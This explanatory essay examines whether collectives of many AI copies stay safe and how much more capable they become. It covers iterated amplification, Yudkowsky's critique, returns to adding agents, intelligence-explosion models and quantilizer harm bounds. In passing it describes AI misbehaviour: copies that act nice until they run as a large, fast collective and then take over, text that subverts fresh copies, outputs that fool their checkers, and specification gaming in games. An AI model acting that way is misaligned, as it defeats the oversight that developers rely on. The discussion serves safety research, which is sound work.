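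Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, asked what Ngo meant by "safer". Ngo answered that the main arguments for danger depend on properties such as agency, unbounded goals and opacity, so an AI with less of them is safer if nothing else changes. Wei Dai thought that there were many separate routes to a bad future and that most kinds of advanced AI would lead to one. He thought the few designs that avoid it may well be highly agentic, so it made no sense to call an AI safer merely because it is less agentic. He would count an AI that can safely do human-level safety research as a success in itself, but not a harmless collective that cannot do the research.

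Wei Dai also pointed to his argument that advanced AI will greatly increase economies of scale by making coordination easier, which would push organizations to grow very large. Ngo doubted that easier coordination would matter much compared with differences in intelligence between systems, and he expected people to resist giving all their resources to one AI whose aims they could not check.

Much of the rest of their exchange concerned the burden of proof. Ngo gave little weight to arguments for catastrophe that nobody had examined in detail, because he thought most arguments about the future are bad. Wei Dai started from a high prior that anything smarter than humans is dangerous unless we know exactly what we are doing. He compared Ngo's position to that of someone before the nuclear age who asks only that the bomb not ignite the atmosphere. They are closer than they sound on the narrower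 point, since a group with fewer aims of its own closes one route to disaster but may leave the others open.

Hobson doubted that "one AI" and "many AIs" are always distinct. As a test, he suggested cutting every cable between two halves of the hardware and seeing whether each half keeps optimizing. Copies of a research assistant would presumably count as many AIs, since either half could continue the project. His borderline case was a method of Paul Christiano's in which one network learns to stand in for an enormous number of assistants.

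### Splitting a question into small steps

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted a way to make trustworthy systems more capable without losing the trustworthiness. His method, *iterated amplification*, starts with a person $H$ and a weak assistant $A_0$. In the amplification step, the person answers hard questions by handing pieces to many copies of $A_0$ and combining their answers. In the distillation step, a developer trains a new model to give the same answers directly and much faster. The new model then takes the assistant's place:

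$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distil}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)).$$

Each round gives the person more capable helpers. The method relies on *factored cognition*, the idea that people can break hard thinking into small pieces for short-lived workers to do separately. Christiano hopes to preserve trustworthiness from one round to the next, as in a proof by induction.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) sketched how such splitting might work for the question of how to run a human mind on a computer. They split the question into approaches, an approach into constraints and models, and a model into hypotheses that someone can compare with observations. The example below illustrates three levels, with invented details.

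1. The top copy names several approaches and gives each to a new copy. One of them has to find out whether we could slice a preserved brain thinly, photograph every slice and rebuild the wiring.
2. That copy lists what would have to be true. It asks one helper how sharp the images must be and another how long the imaging would take. A third has to find out whether the images are enough to predict how strongly one neuron drives the next.
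3. The third helper gives one hypothesis to each of its own helpers. One of these receives the hypothesis that a larger junction between two neurons means a stronger connection, with a table of measured sizes and strengths. It checks the fit, reports the result and ends.

Each copy then reports its answer to the copy that asked it. If the fit is poor, the third helper reports that images alone are not enough, the copy above it notes that the approach needs another kind of measurement, and the top copy weighs that against the other approaches. If each copy asks four others, three levels of delegation use 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 copies, and a fourth level brings the total to 341. If each copy works for one day, together they do nearly a year of work, though none needs a goal that lasts longer than a day.

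In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that systems go wrong because of particular optimization pressures inside them. He plans to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding the pressures, and repeat. He never claimed that combining trustworthy agents automatically produces a trustworthy system.

### Whether the steps add up

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do the combining. He drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese answers by following written rules for handling symbols. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole understands Chinese, but the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food he likes. Christiano's organization seemed to him a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", in which people live for a day and pass messages without anyone seeing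 the whole. If the bureaucracy understands something that none of its workers understands, the workers can't apply their good intentions to it.

His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing the enormous table of second derivatives. The method was already out of date, but he chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to build with it. Workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, and who can get as far as algebra before they stop at the end of the day, might never invent the method. In that case the organization is safe but cannot do the research. Or they might carry out, step by step, a larger program that does the understanding for them. The safety of the organization then depends on that program, and no worker can vouch for its safety.

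Christiano agreed with much of this. If trustworthy workers carry out an untrustworthy computation, he wrote, "we're back to square one". He thought the disagreement was about how far people can divide cognitive work. He proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results, then running the experiment.

The commenters made the disagreement more precise by varying how long each worker lives. One sceptic thought that 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each could probably match one scientist with a year. The same sceptic did not believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, although they would have about ten thousand times as much total time. The reason is that someone with a week can spend a day or two learning what others have found and still add to it, while someone with ten minutes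 can only pass along pieces of an idea that nobody grasps. Another commenter feared that in serious research even a week might be spent entirely on catching up.

A defender answered that workers can divide knowledge as well as labour. One worker can know one constraint on a theory, another can know a second, and others can reason about whatever theory satisfies both. On this view, people can divide among themselves any knowledge they can write down formally, and intuition only helps them reach the same conclusions sooner.

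Flashes of insight are harder to divide among workers. An organization could imitate them by generating a huge number of proposals and checking each one, but that is a powerful search, and it may turn up a proposal that fools the checkers. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that passes every test of whether it solves Rubik's Cubes but also uses the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Christiano's answer was to have a smarter overseer that can see into the weaker agent's thinking, along with techniques for finding the situations where the agent would behave worst. He called both hard problems. Checking a proposal is often easier than inventing it, which helps his case, but the organization is then only as safe as its checks.

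Evidence for this view has been slow to arrive. In the comments, a defender predicted that within one or two years there would be good demonstrations of people splitting problems like Yudkowsky's into tiny pieces. Two years later, the same person reported reasonable progress on easier physics problems, but much more slowly than hoped.

Amodei's research assistants would be less limited than the workers in Yudkowsky's example. They already know calculus and can work for days or weeks, so they could probably understand most of what their team was doing. This weakens Yudkowsky's objection, because able workers can reach hard insights and judge how the team uses them. But it also weakens the original assurance, because a copy that understands the whole project and works on it for weeks is much less bounded than one that checks a table, and the team's safety then depends on that copy's goals.

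### From one copy to billions

*The IABIED statement is not literally true* argues that if each copy is as decent as a good colleague, an enormous collective of copies would probably be decent too. The title refers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. The post's writer set out to find one counterexample to that claim. Commenters call him David, and he works at the European AI Office but was giving his personal views.

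David first imagined scanning the brains of some clever and benevolent friends and running billions of copies of them at 100 times normal speed. The copies would probably soon surpass the rest of humanity in science, economics and war, but he does not think they would kill everyone. To guard against drifting from their original values, they could take precautions such as switching off every copy after 20 subjective years, keeping most copies less than one year old and having a young copy watch each old one. At that speed, 20 subjective years would take 73 days, and one subjective year would take less than four days.

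Next he supposed that developers use methods like today's to make an AI about as able and decent as those friends. They can test and retrain it safely, because a single copy at human speed could not take over the world any more than one of the friends could. Billions of fast copies would meet the book's definition of a superintelligence. David expects them to behave, because some copy would notice when others were going wrong.

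J Bostock, a commenter, expected scaling to billions of assistants to go horribly. He cited the "infinite backrooms", experiments in which language models talk to each other at great length and end up discussing spirals, candles and the void. David replied that those conversations had no structure and suggested a steady supply of fresh copies that read only the latest messages and keep the others on topic. Another commenter pointed out that one piece of text might subvert every fresh copy in the same way. Replacing copies would then favour whichever text does this best.

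Mistakes about values are also harder to correct than mistakes about facts, because experiments can expose a false conclusion about chemistry but not a wrong conclusion about what is right. Fresh copies may reach the same wrong conclusion once they have as much power and have talked among themselves for as long. Bostock added that nobody has a real solution for a model whose strategy is to be nice at normal speed and take over when it runs as a massive, fast collective. David thought that a human-level AI would find it hard to keep such a strategy through training.

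Some of the doubt would apply even if the workers were human. A commenter called plex expected ideas spreading among a huge number of similar minds to have extreme effects, even if the minds began as copies of a friendly person. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, noted that a civilization differs from any one of its members and might build a different, far more dangerous AI, as humans seem likely to do. Another commenter thought that restarting the copies often enough might prevent such problems, but that a rival who never restarted their copies would win.

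In his replies, David conceded that the plan is deeply irresponsible and has a worrying chance of causing extinction. He defended only the claim that it is less than 90% likely to fail, and he expected developers to go on to faster and more unified minds. His scenario does favour caution in one way, though he makes little of it, because the number of copies is easier to control than the intelligence of a new model. A developer can run ten copies, then a thousand, and look for trouble at each size, much as Crawley and Tanaka recommend. This helps only if the trouble appears while the group is still too small to do serious harm.

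## The view that more copies bring speed but little added ability

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the difference between a thousand copies and a billion is smaller than it sounds. In an October 2026 essay he argued that extra agents help a developer get answers sooner but help much less with problems that were too hard for a small team. He agrees that Amodei's country of geniuses would be extraordinary, but he considers the intelligence of each member crucial to that picture. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

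### Kinds of diminishing returns

Naam ranks the ways a group's output can grow as a developer adds agents, from fastest to slowest. Independent jobs, such as translating a thousand separate documents, come close to linear growth, in which twice as many agents do twice the work. Under a power law with diminishing returns, output grows as the number of agents raised to some power below 1. Logarithmic growth eventually falls behind any power law, because each doubling adds the same amount. Growth can be slower still if each doubling adds less than the one before, and output may then reach a ceiling.

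Every row of the table starts with one agent and gains one unit of output from the first doubling, as in Naam's comparison. The last column is calculated.

| Kind of return | What more agents do | Output added by a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Twice the agents give twice the output | About 1 billion |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | Doubling output takes 4 times the agents | About 76,000 |
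| Power law, exponent 0.2 | Doubling output takes 32 times the agents | About 420 |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | Doubling output takes 1,024 times the agents | About 97 |
| Logarithmic | Each doubling adds the same amount | About 30 |
| Flatter than logarithmic | Each doubling adds half as much as the last | About 2 |

Experiments with small teams are weak evidence about which row of the table applies. With ten agents, the last two power laws give gains of 3.9 and 3.6 units and the logarithm gives 3.3, so noisy experiments could easily fail to distinguish them. With a billion agents, they differ by up to a factor of fourteen.

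Naam reads the evidence as showing logarithmic returns or worse. In the main phase of training, a model's errors at predicting text fall as a power law in the computing used. When a finished model spends longer thinking about a question, its test scores often rise roughly logarithmically. Some results for teams of agents flatten more sharply. For example, the newsletter Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests, the largest improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten.

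He also cites figures showing that OpenAI's research staff used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If this relationship followed a power law, I calculate that its exponent would be about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take roughly a thousand times the tokens. I would not treat this as a measure of what extra agents are worth, because researchers use tokens for many things besides experiments, and experiments need chips of their own. The staff may also have used the tokens to choose better experiments. Still, the figures are good evidence that a large increase in AI activity can speed up a real research organization only a little.

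Naam's main concern is *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. He argues that logarithmic returns are too weak to sustain this loop if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. For example, copies might produce 100 units of research a month and need 100 units to double the efficiency of their software. Each doubling lets the developer run twice as many copies on the same chips, but under logarithmic returns it adds only a fixed amount of research, say 10 units a month. If each doubling also takes 20% more research than the last, the copies produce 110 units a month after the first doubling and need 120 for the second. After ten doublings they produce 200 units a month and need 619 for the next, which takes about three months instead of the one month the first doubling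 took.

He expects that a runaway loop would also need new concepts. Parallel agents are useful for searching among variations of a known design, but he sees much less evidence that they help with conceptual breakthroughs. He holds these views tentatively because there are few experiments with large teams, and he expects to revise them as more appear.

### The exponent λ

Economists describe crowding in research with a single number, written λ (lambda). If $N$ researchers work at the same time,

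$$\text{rate of progress} = c\,N^{\lambda},$$

where $c$ is a constant. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When it is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste because people repeat each other's work or wait for each other. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

Small differences in λ matter a great deal when the population is very large. With a million times as many researchers, progress would be 1,000 times as fast if λ is 0.5, about 16,000 times as fast if it is 0.7, and a million times as fast if it is 1. These calculations assume that λ stays the same from the first researcher to the last.

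The exponent λ applies to the number of workers and not to their speed, because a worker who thinks ten times faster does not get in anyone's way. A million copies would outnumber a human staff of 10,000 by a hundred to one, which multiplies progress by 10 to 25 if λ is between 0.5 and 0.7. If each copy runs around the clock at ten times human speed, it also does as much work in a week as 42 people. That factor counts in full, so the copies would progress at roughly 420 to 1,050 times the human rate. Treating them as 42 million ordinary workers would give only 65 to 340 times. On these assumptions, the copies would gain more from working fast and without breaks than from being numerous, but their experiments would not finish any sooner.

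Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has estimated λ for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at between 0.5 and 0.7. Jack Clark (2026) describes part of the calculation in *Import AI 475*. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total to match one agent's performance, so each member used about half as many as the single agent. Because the members work at the same time, the team in theory finishes in half the time. Doubling the speed with four agents means $4^{\lambda} = 2$, so λ is 0.5. Across Ord's range of estimates, ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as many tokens for a single agent.

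Ord noted that this closely matches economists' estimates for human teams. The result is surprising for workers who can read each other's notes instantly, and it may not last. Until recently, OpenAI trained its reasoning models to think alone, and Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems there, has said that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. The company now trains some models alongside other agents. Understanding AI suggests that AI research could also suit teams better than most work does, because researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams helped most on long tasks where progress can be checked along the way.

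Ord's exponent may seem to contradict Naam's logarithms, but they answer different questions. Ord asked how many tokens one agent would need to match a team. Naam asks how much harder a problem the team can solve. Suppose that a score $s$ rises with the logarithm of the tokens $T$ that one agent spends, so that $s = a + b\log T$. If $N$ agents are worth $N^{\lambda}$ times as many tokens, the team's score is higher by

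$$b\,\lambda \log N.$$

The gain is logarithmic in the number of agents for any λ, and lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 only halves the slope, so Ord and Naam can both be right.

It is harder to tell which of the two describes AI research. If progress comes mostly from many modest improvements that a single agent could find, then the number the team finds per month matters, and λ is the right measure. If it comes from rare ideas that are hard to find at all, Naam's curve is closer to the truth.

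### The models that predict an explosion

Forecasters who expect automated research to speed up dramatically assume a higher exponent. According to Naam, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's paper for the research organization Forethought has AI supplying the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. In their illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which puts λ near 1.4 (because $2^{1.4} \approx 2.6$). If every doubling had that effect, a million times as many researchers would make progress nearly 200 million times as fast (this report's calculation).

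An exponent above 1 means that each new researcher makes the others more productive, perhaps because a larger group can specialize more. This happens in some kinds of work. Naam objects that experiments with teams of agents have shown gains far below what either model assumes.

Whether progress feeds itself depends on λ and on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of useful work a developer gets from a given set of chips, and let δ describe the rising difficulty. Then

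$$\text{growth rate of } S = c\,\frac{N^{\lambda}}{S^{\delta}}.$$

Once copies do all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the developer run twice as many researchers on the same hardware. $N$ is then proportional to $S$, and the growth rate is proportional to $S^{\lambda-\delta}$. If λ is larger than δ, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If δ is larger, progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising.

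For example, let λ be 0.6. With δ at 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before, so an endless series of doublings would fit into less than eight times the length of the first. In practice, something would interrupt the series long before that. With δ at 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. With Davidson and Eth's exponent, the loop can run away for any δ below 1, and with Chan and colleagues' exponent, it can do so for δ up to about 1.4.

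Forecasters usually estimate the two numbers together from history. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the formula implies that

$$\frac{\lambda}{\delta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

If efficiency has doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, the ratio is 2 and the loop runs away. This is the main reason some forecasters expect an explosion, and it does not depend on λ being high. If λ has been 0.6 for human researchers, δ must also be lower to fit the same record, and the ratio stays the same. A low λ would be reassuring only if AI agents worked together worse than the people whose record the forecast uses. Clark reports that Ord had hoped for this and that his estimate disappointed him.

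People still disagree about how to interpret the record. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a post from September 2026, Naam calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself (its strength is 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is just enough). He called the calibration tentative and pointed out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a survey of the debate, describes a similar conclusion by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, and they estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

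### How many researchers a project can use

All of these models treat λ as a constant, which implies that a developer can make progress as fast as it likes by hiring enough researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, says he thinks this is implausible. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

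A second factory with the same machines doubles the number of robots made, but a second research team adds nothing if it only discovers the same algorithm as the first. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible *parallelization technology*. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once and the software Anthropic has written to coordinate teams of agents.

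In his model the effective research effort $E$ is whichever is smaller, the raw effort $R$ or the amount $P$ that existing parallelization technology can absorb:

$$E = \min(R, P).$$

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough tools and methods to use 10,000. If it suddenly had a million, only 10,000 would contribute. With λ at 0.5, progress would become about 3 times as fast ($10^{0.5}$), whereas the usual models would predict 32 times ($1{,}000^{0.5}$). After that, the laboratory could go faster only by improving $P$, which also takes research.

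What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly $P$ grows:

- If it grows at least as fast as the effective number of researchers, the usual models are right.
- If it grows faster than technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it grows only fast enough for ordinary exponential progress, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

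Trammell thinks automating research will probably still produce an explosion, but that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, particularly about its timing. He thinks parallelization technology has historically kept up well enough that a shortage of researchers held back progress more often than limits on parallelization did. If so, the past record would be weak evidence about a world where researchers are suddenly plentiful.

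AI research has two bottlenecks of this sort. One is that experiments have to happen partly in sequence. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, and more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once without shortening any of them much. Suppose a research cycle takes six days of planning and programming and four days of training. Even if unlimited copies could reduce the six days to nothing, the cycle would still take four days, so progress would be 2.5 times as fast.

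A laboratory can't get around this by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell calculates that if each parameter in a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure far larger than the observable universe. A laboratory has to choose which experiments to run, and good choices depend on earlier results. Copies and experiments also need the same chips, so a developer that runs more copies has fewer chips for experiments, and the copies have fewer results to work from.

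The other bottleneck is coordination. A million researchers help only if they make different plans, learn from each other's results and spread out over the promising directions. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when machines take over the research, because copies can share what they know much more easily than people can. But copies also share their blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. He thinks developers could eventually make copies more varied than any human team, because neural networks are far easier to modify than brains.

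Nobody has measured how fast $P$ grows, so we cannot tell from Trammell's argument whether the ceiling is near ten thousand agents or ten billion. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents stop helping, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

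### Trading speed for ability

If Naam is right about each individual model, and a thousand copies solve much the same problems as ten, only sooner, then in most fields the larger group just saves time. In AI research, though, one of those problems may be how to build a better model. According to Understanding AI, the next model gets smarter even though the agents running the experiments don't.

A laboratory that needs three years to develop three generations of models could do it in one year if its research went three times as fast. At the end of that year, its system would be two generations more able than it would otherwise have been. This is one way a collective could build a system more intelligent than any of its members, as Bostrom thought possible. A developer also gets a real advantage from being ahead of its rivals or of the people working on safety.

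Brown does not expect AI research to go a hundred times faster soon, though he has not ruled out three times. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, tripling the pace takes about five to nine times the present research workforce, and a hundredfold increase takes about 700 to 10,000 times (our calculation). For a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, a hundredfold increase would take 700,000 to 10 million workers. Epoch AI's median of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI falls within that range. So if copies could do the whole job, a shortage of copies probably would not prevent a hundredfold increase, but the group would still have to wait for its experiments.

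Naam also notes that Anthropic says more powerful AI has been key to keeping up its current pace, which suggests that some of the added speed only prevents a slowdown. He adds that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their scores on programming tests had led people to expect.

The best evidence that the exchange has begun comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal records. According to Noahpinion, METR was confident that faster growth in training hardware did not cause an acceleration of progress in late 2025, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The jump was about a factor of two. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, by the economist Robin Hanson in Overcoming Bias, lists other ways people have interpreted it: a single jump that will not repeat, tests that have become too easy, or models that Anthropic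 has tuned to the metrics. METR relied on Anthropic's own index and on data that outsiders cannot check. Even at face value, a doubling needs only about three to four times as much effective research labour at Ord's values of λ (arithmetic), so it is compatible with both strong and weak views of what copies can do.

Others expect much faster gains. Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects them within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures). He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the same comparison in a piece that Noahpinion quotes. In 2023, models could not reliably add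 four-digit numbers, and this year a large group of them solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Patel thinks AI research also contains many easy discoveries that a persistent system with superhuman abilities could find.

The comparison with mathematical proof works well for the parts of AI research that are programming and small tests. It is weaker for the rest, because a computer can often check a finished proof quickly, but finding out whether a training method works on a large model may require training one. I expect the speed from extra copies to turn into ability fastest where small experiments predict the results of large ones.

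### Skills that a datacenter can practise

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that a datacenter of geniuses, cut off from the economy, would improve only at what it can practise and measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed thinks the datacenter would seem to approach superintelligence on its own tests, but its gains would not carry over to the outside world.

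Reed starts by observing that today's models are good at the things developers have let them practise. Companies build training exercises one at a time, and one supplier says an engineer may spend a week on an exercise that corrects a single weakness. Programming has been unusually easy to teach because programs are text and the internet is full of them. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of anyone doing it. He gives the example of the board game Dominion. Claude can write persuasively about its strategy but isn't very good at playing it, because writing good advice and winning games are different skills.

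Reed argues that even if better algorithms let models learn from less data, as people do, this would not help where there is no data. He makes a similar argument against having the copies simulate what they need. A simulator can only be as good as its designers' understanding of the task, and the designers could not tell whether a change had improved a skill they cannot test. Even in programming, automatic graders approve many changes that the people who maintain the software would reject. The problem is worse in business and politics, where the relevant facts are choices that millions of people have not made yet.

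The strongest objection Reed considers is that the copies might invent a method of learning on the job, leave the datacenter and quickly pick up everything else. He doubts that they could judge such a method without a wide range of real problems to try it on. This doubt is the weakest part of his case, because people develop general learning skills on school exercises that have little to do with their later jobs, and he gives no evidence that a model could not do the same.

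Hanson, in Overcoming Bias, treats the same question as one about the nature of intelligence. If ability depends on a few general tricks for learning, then superhuman skill at mathematics and programming should soon carry over to other work. If it depends on many separate skills, developers will have to work on each one. He leans towards the second view and points out that AI has made little progress in most jobs outside programming.

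Reed's conclusion is about a sealed datacenter, which no leading developer has. Copies of the model that does research also serve customers, and if the customers share their records, the developer gets some of the practice data that Reed says it lacks. The copies' narrowness would also be a problem, because the skills that a datacenter can practise and measure include programming, AI research and breaking into computers. Hanson concedes that one AI far ahead of the others in the security side of programming could upset the balance of power, though he thinks this matters less if several firms sell similar systems.

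Reed's argument poses a problem for the plan to put many copies to work on alignment. A copy that tries to make a model more efficient can measure the result within hours or days. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a model much more capable than its makers will keep pursuing what they intend. If copies improve fastest at what they can measure, a large population of them should be better at building the next model than at making sure it is safe.

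## Whether limits on each copy limit the group

Drexler and Christiano both hoped that an organization of limited workers could also stay limited, and their critics replied mostly with thought experiments. Part of this disagreement is a matter of arithmetic, because researchers have a way to count how much optimization a result took and at least one design for a worker that supplies only a fixed amount of it.

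### Counting optimization in bits

Yudkowsky proposed the count in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes, from worst to best, and a baseline, which is the probability of each outcome when nobody is optimizing. Let $P$ be the baseline probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the one that happened. The optimization power is then

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P} \text{ bits.}$$

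If a random choice would do as well one time in 1,024, the result took 10 bits of optimization. One time in a million is about 20 bits, and each further bit halves the probability. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because real optimizers reach results that are extremely unlikely by chance. For example, a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would not come close to producing a play as good as Shakespeare's.

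The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. Any program that runs took a great many bits compared with random typing, but it may have taken almost none compared with the work of a good programmer. Yudkowsky noticed that people tend to use their own ability as the baseline, so a solution that seems obvious to them appears to need no optimization, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of several such measures, says the baseline can describe what we expect if we do nothing or if we take some default action. For a population of research assistants, a sensible default is the work that trusted human researchers would have done in their place.

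Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that its formula leaves out the number of attempts. Another reader later distinguished *power*, which an outsider can see in the results, from *effort*, the work that a particular searcher does. A developer who stops each copy after two hours limits that copy's effort, but the group's power depends on how it combines what the copies find.

### Many attempts and many parts

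Suppose a team wants a better recipe for training a small model. The recipe has ten parts, such as the learning rate and the mixture of data, and each part has ten options, so there are ten billion possible recipes.

The team could have a million copies each pick a whole recipe at random and test it, then keep the best one. The winner would typically rank around 10,000th out of the ten billion. That is one in a million, or 20 bits, and doubling the number of copies would add one more bit. (How much better the winning recipe performs depends on how widely the scores vary.)

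Alternatively, ten copies could take one part each. Each copy tests its ten options while the other nine parts stay fixed, and keeps the best. After 100 tests the team has the best possible recipe, which amounts to 33 bits of selection. Each copy chose among only ten options, so it contributed 3.3 bits. The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. If a million copies each picked the better of two options for a different part of one plan, they could contribute a million bits in total, compared with 20 bits from picking the best of a million separate attempts (arithmetic).

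Dividing the recipe among copies works only if the best option for one part doesn't depend on the others and each copy can test its own part. If the best learning rate depends on the mixture of data, the copies have to go back and adjust to each other's choices, and they may settle on a recipe that is good but not the best. If they can't test anything until the whole recipe is finished, dividing the work gains nothing and the team has to go back to trying whole recipes. Yudkowsky and Christiano's dispute about splitting hard thinking into small steps is relevant here too, because the property that makes Christiano's amplification capable also lets small contributions from limited workers add up to a very large total.

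A group can achieve a large number of bits without being a strong optimizer. For example, a million copies that each translate one document well produce a joint result that luck would never produce. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, and said that he did not equate it with raw bits in any one of them. He also suggested describing something as an optimizer when assuming that it has a goal predicts its behaviour better than any simpler description does. An observer can predict what the translators will do just by knowing that each copy translates whatever it receives. But if a team keeps finding new ways around whatever blocks its project, the observer will predict its behaviour better by starting from the project's goal.

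### An assistant that holds back

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a *quantilizer* that uses a fixed number of bits of optimization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer needs a baseline distribution over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by how useful it expects them to be and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. If $q$ is 0.01, it picks from the best 1%, which uses 6.6 bits.

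MIRI gives the example of a system that is told to reduce cancer, but not told to avoid doing so by giving people some other fatal illness. A system that looks for the highest score might choose that, but hardly any human researcher would, so the baseline gives the action a tiny probability and the quantilizer will almost never pick it.

Ryan Carey, then at Oxford University, set out the mathematics behind "almost never" in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey 2019). If the baseline takes action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability

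$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

The quantilizer drops the worst actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest by $1/q$, so no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely. Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which nobody needs to know in advance. As long as harm is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

Under Taylor's bound, a quantilizer that picks from the best 10% causes at most 10 times the baseline's expected harm, and one that picks from the best 1% causes at most 100 times as much. Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm within this bound.

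The bound protects against disasters only if the baseline rarely causes them. If ordinary people cause a disaster once in every hundred tries, a limit of 100 times the baseline rate allows a disaster on every try. Carey also showed that the guarantee fails when actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. The baseline may then look acceptable only because a few very good actions make up for many bad ones, and the quantilizer might pick only the bad ones.

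Carey tested the idea on three simple games in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, an agent can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing. By the designer's standard, they did better in all three games than agents trained to maximize the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one game and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. This is modest support for the method, and all the tests used single agents.

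### Many quantilizers at once

Suppose $m$ copies are all quantilizers, each with its own task, and the baseline workers would act independently. If the harms simply add up, the limit on each copy carries over to the group. The total expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the baseline total, though it can still grow with the number of copies. If a careful human worker would cause one serious accident in a billion tasks, then over a million tasks human workers would cause 0.001 accidents on average, and quantilizers at $q = 0.01$ would cause at most 0.1 on average.

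Some harms happen only if every copy contributes a step. If the harmful step for copy $i$ is $s_i$, the chance that all of them happen is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} Q_i(s_i) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{m} \prod_{i=1}^{m} D_i(s_i).$$

Each copy can make its own step $1/q$ times as likely, and these factors multiply. For example, suppose a harm needs ten steps, one from each of ten copies with $q = 0.01$, and a baseline worker would take each step one time in a hundred. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions.

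| How the ten steps are chosen | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|
| Ten baseline workers, independently | $10^{-20}$ |
| One quantilizer picks the whole ten-step plan | At most $10^{-18}$ |
| Ten quantilizers pick one step each | At most 1 |

The last row is an upper bound, not an estimate of how likely the harm is in practice. The chance would be 1 only if each harmful step made up all of a copy's best 1% of options. If the harmful steps are no more useful than other actions, each makes up about a hundredth of those options, and the joint chance stays at $10^{-20}$. If each makes up a tenth, the joint chance is $10^{-10}$, ten billion times the baseline.

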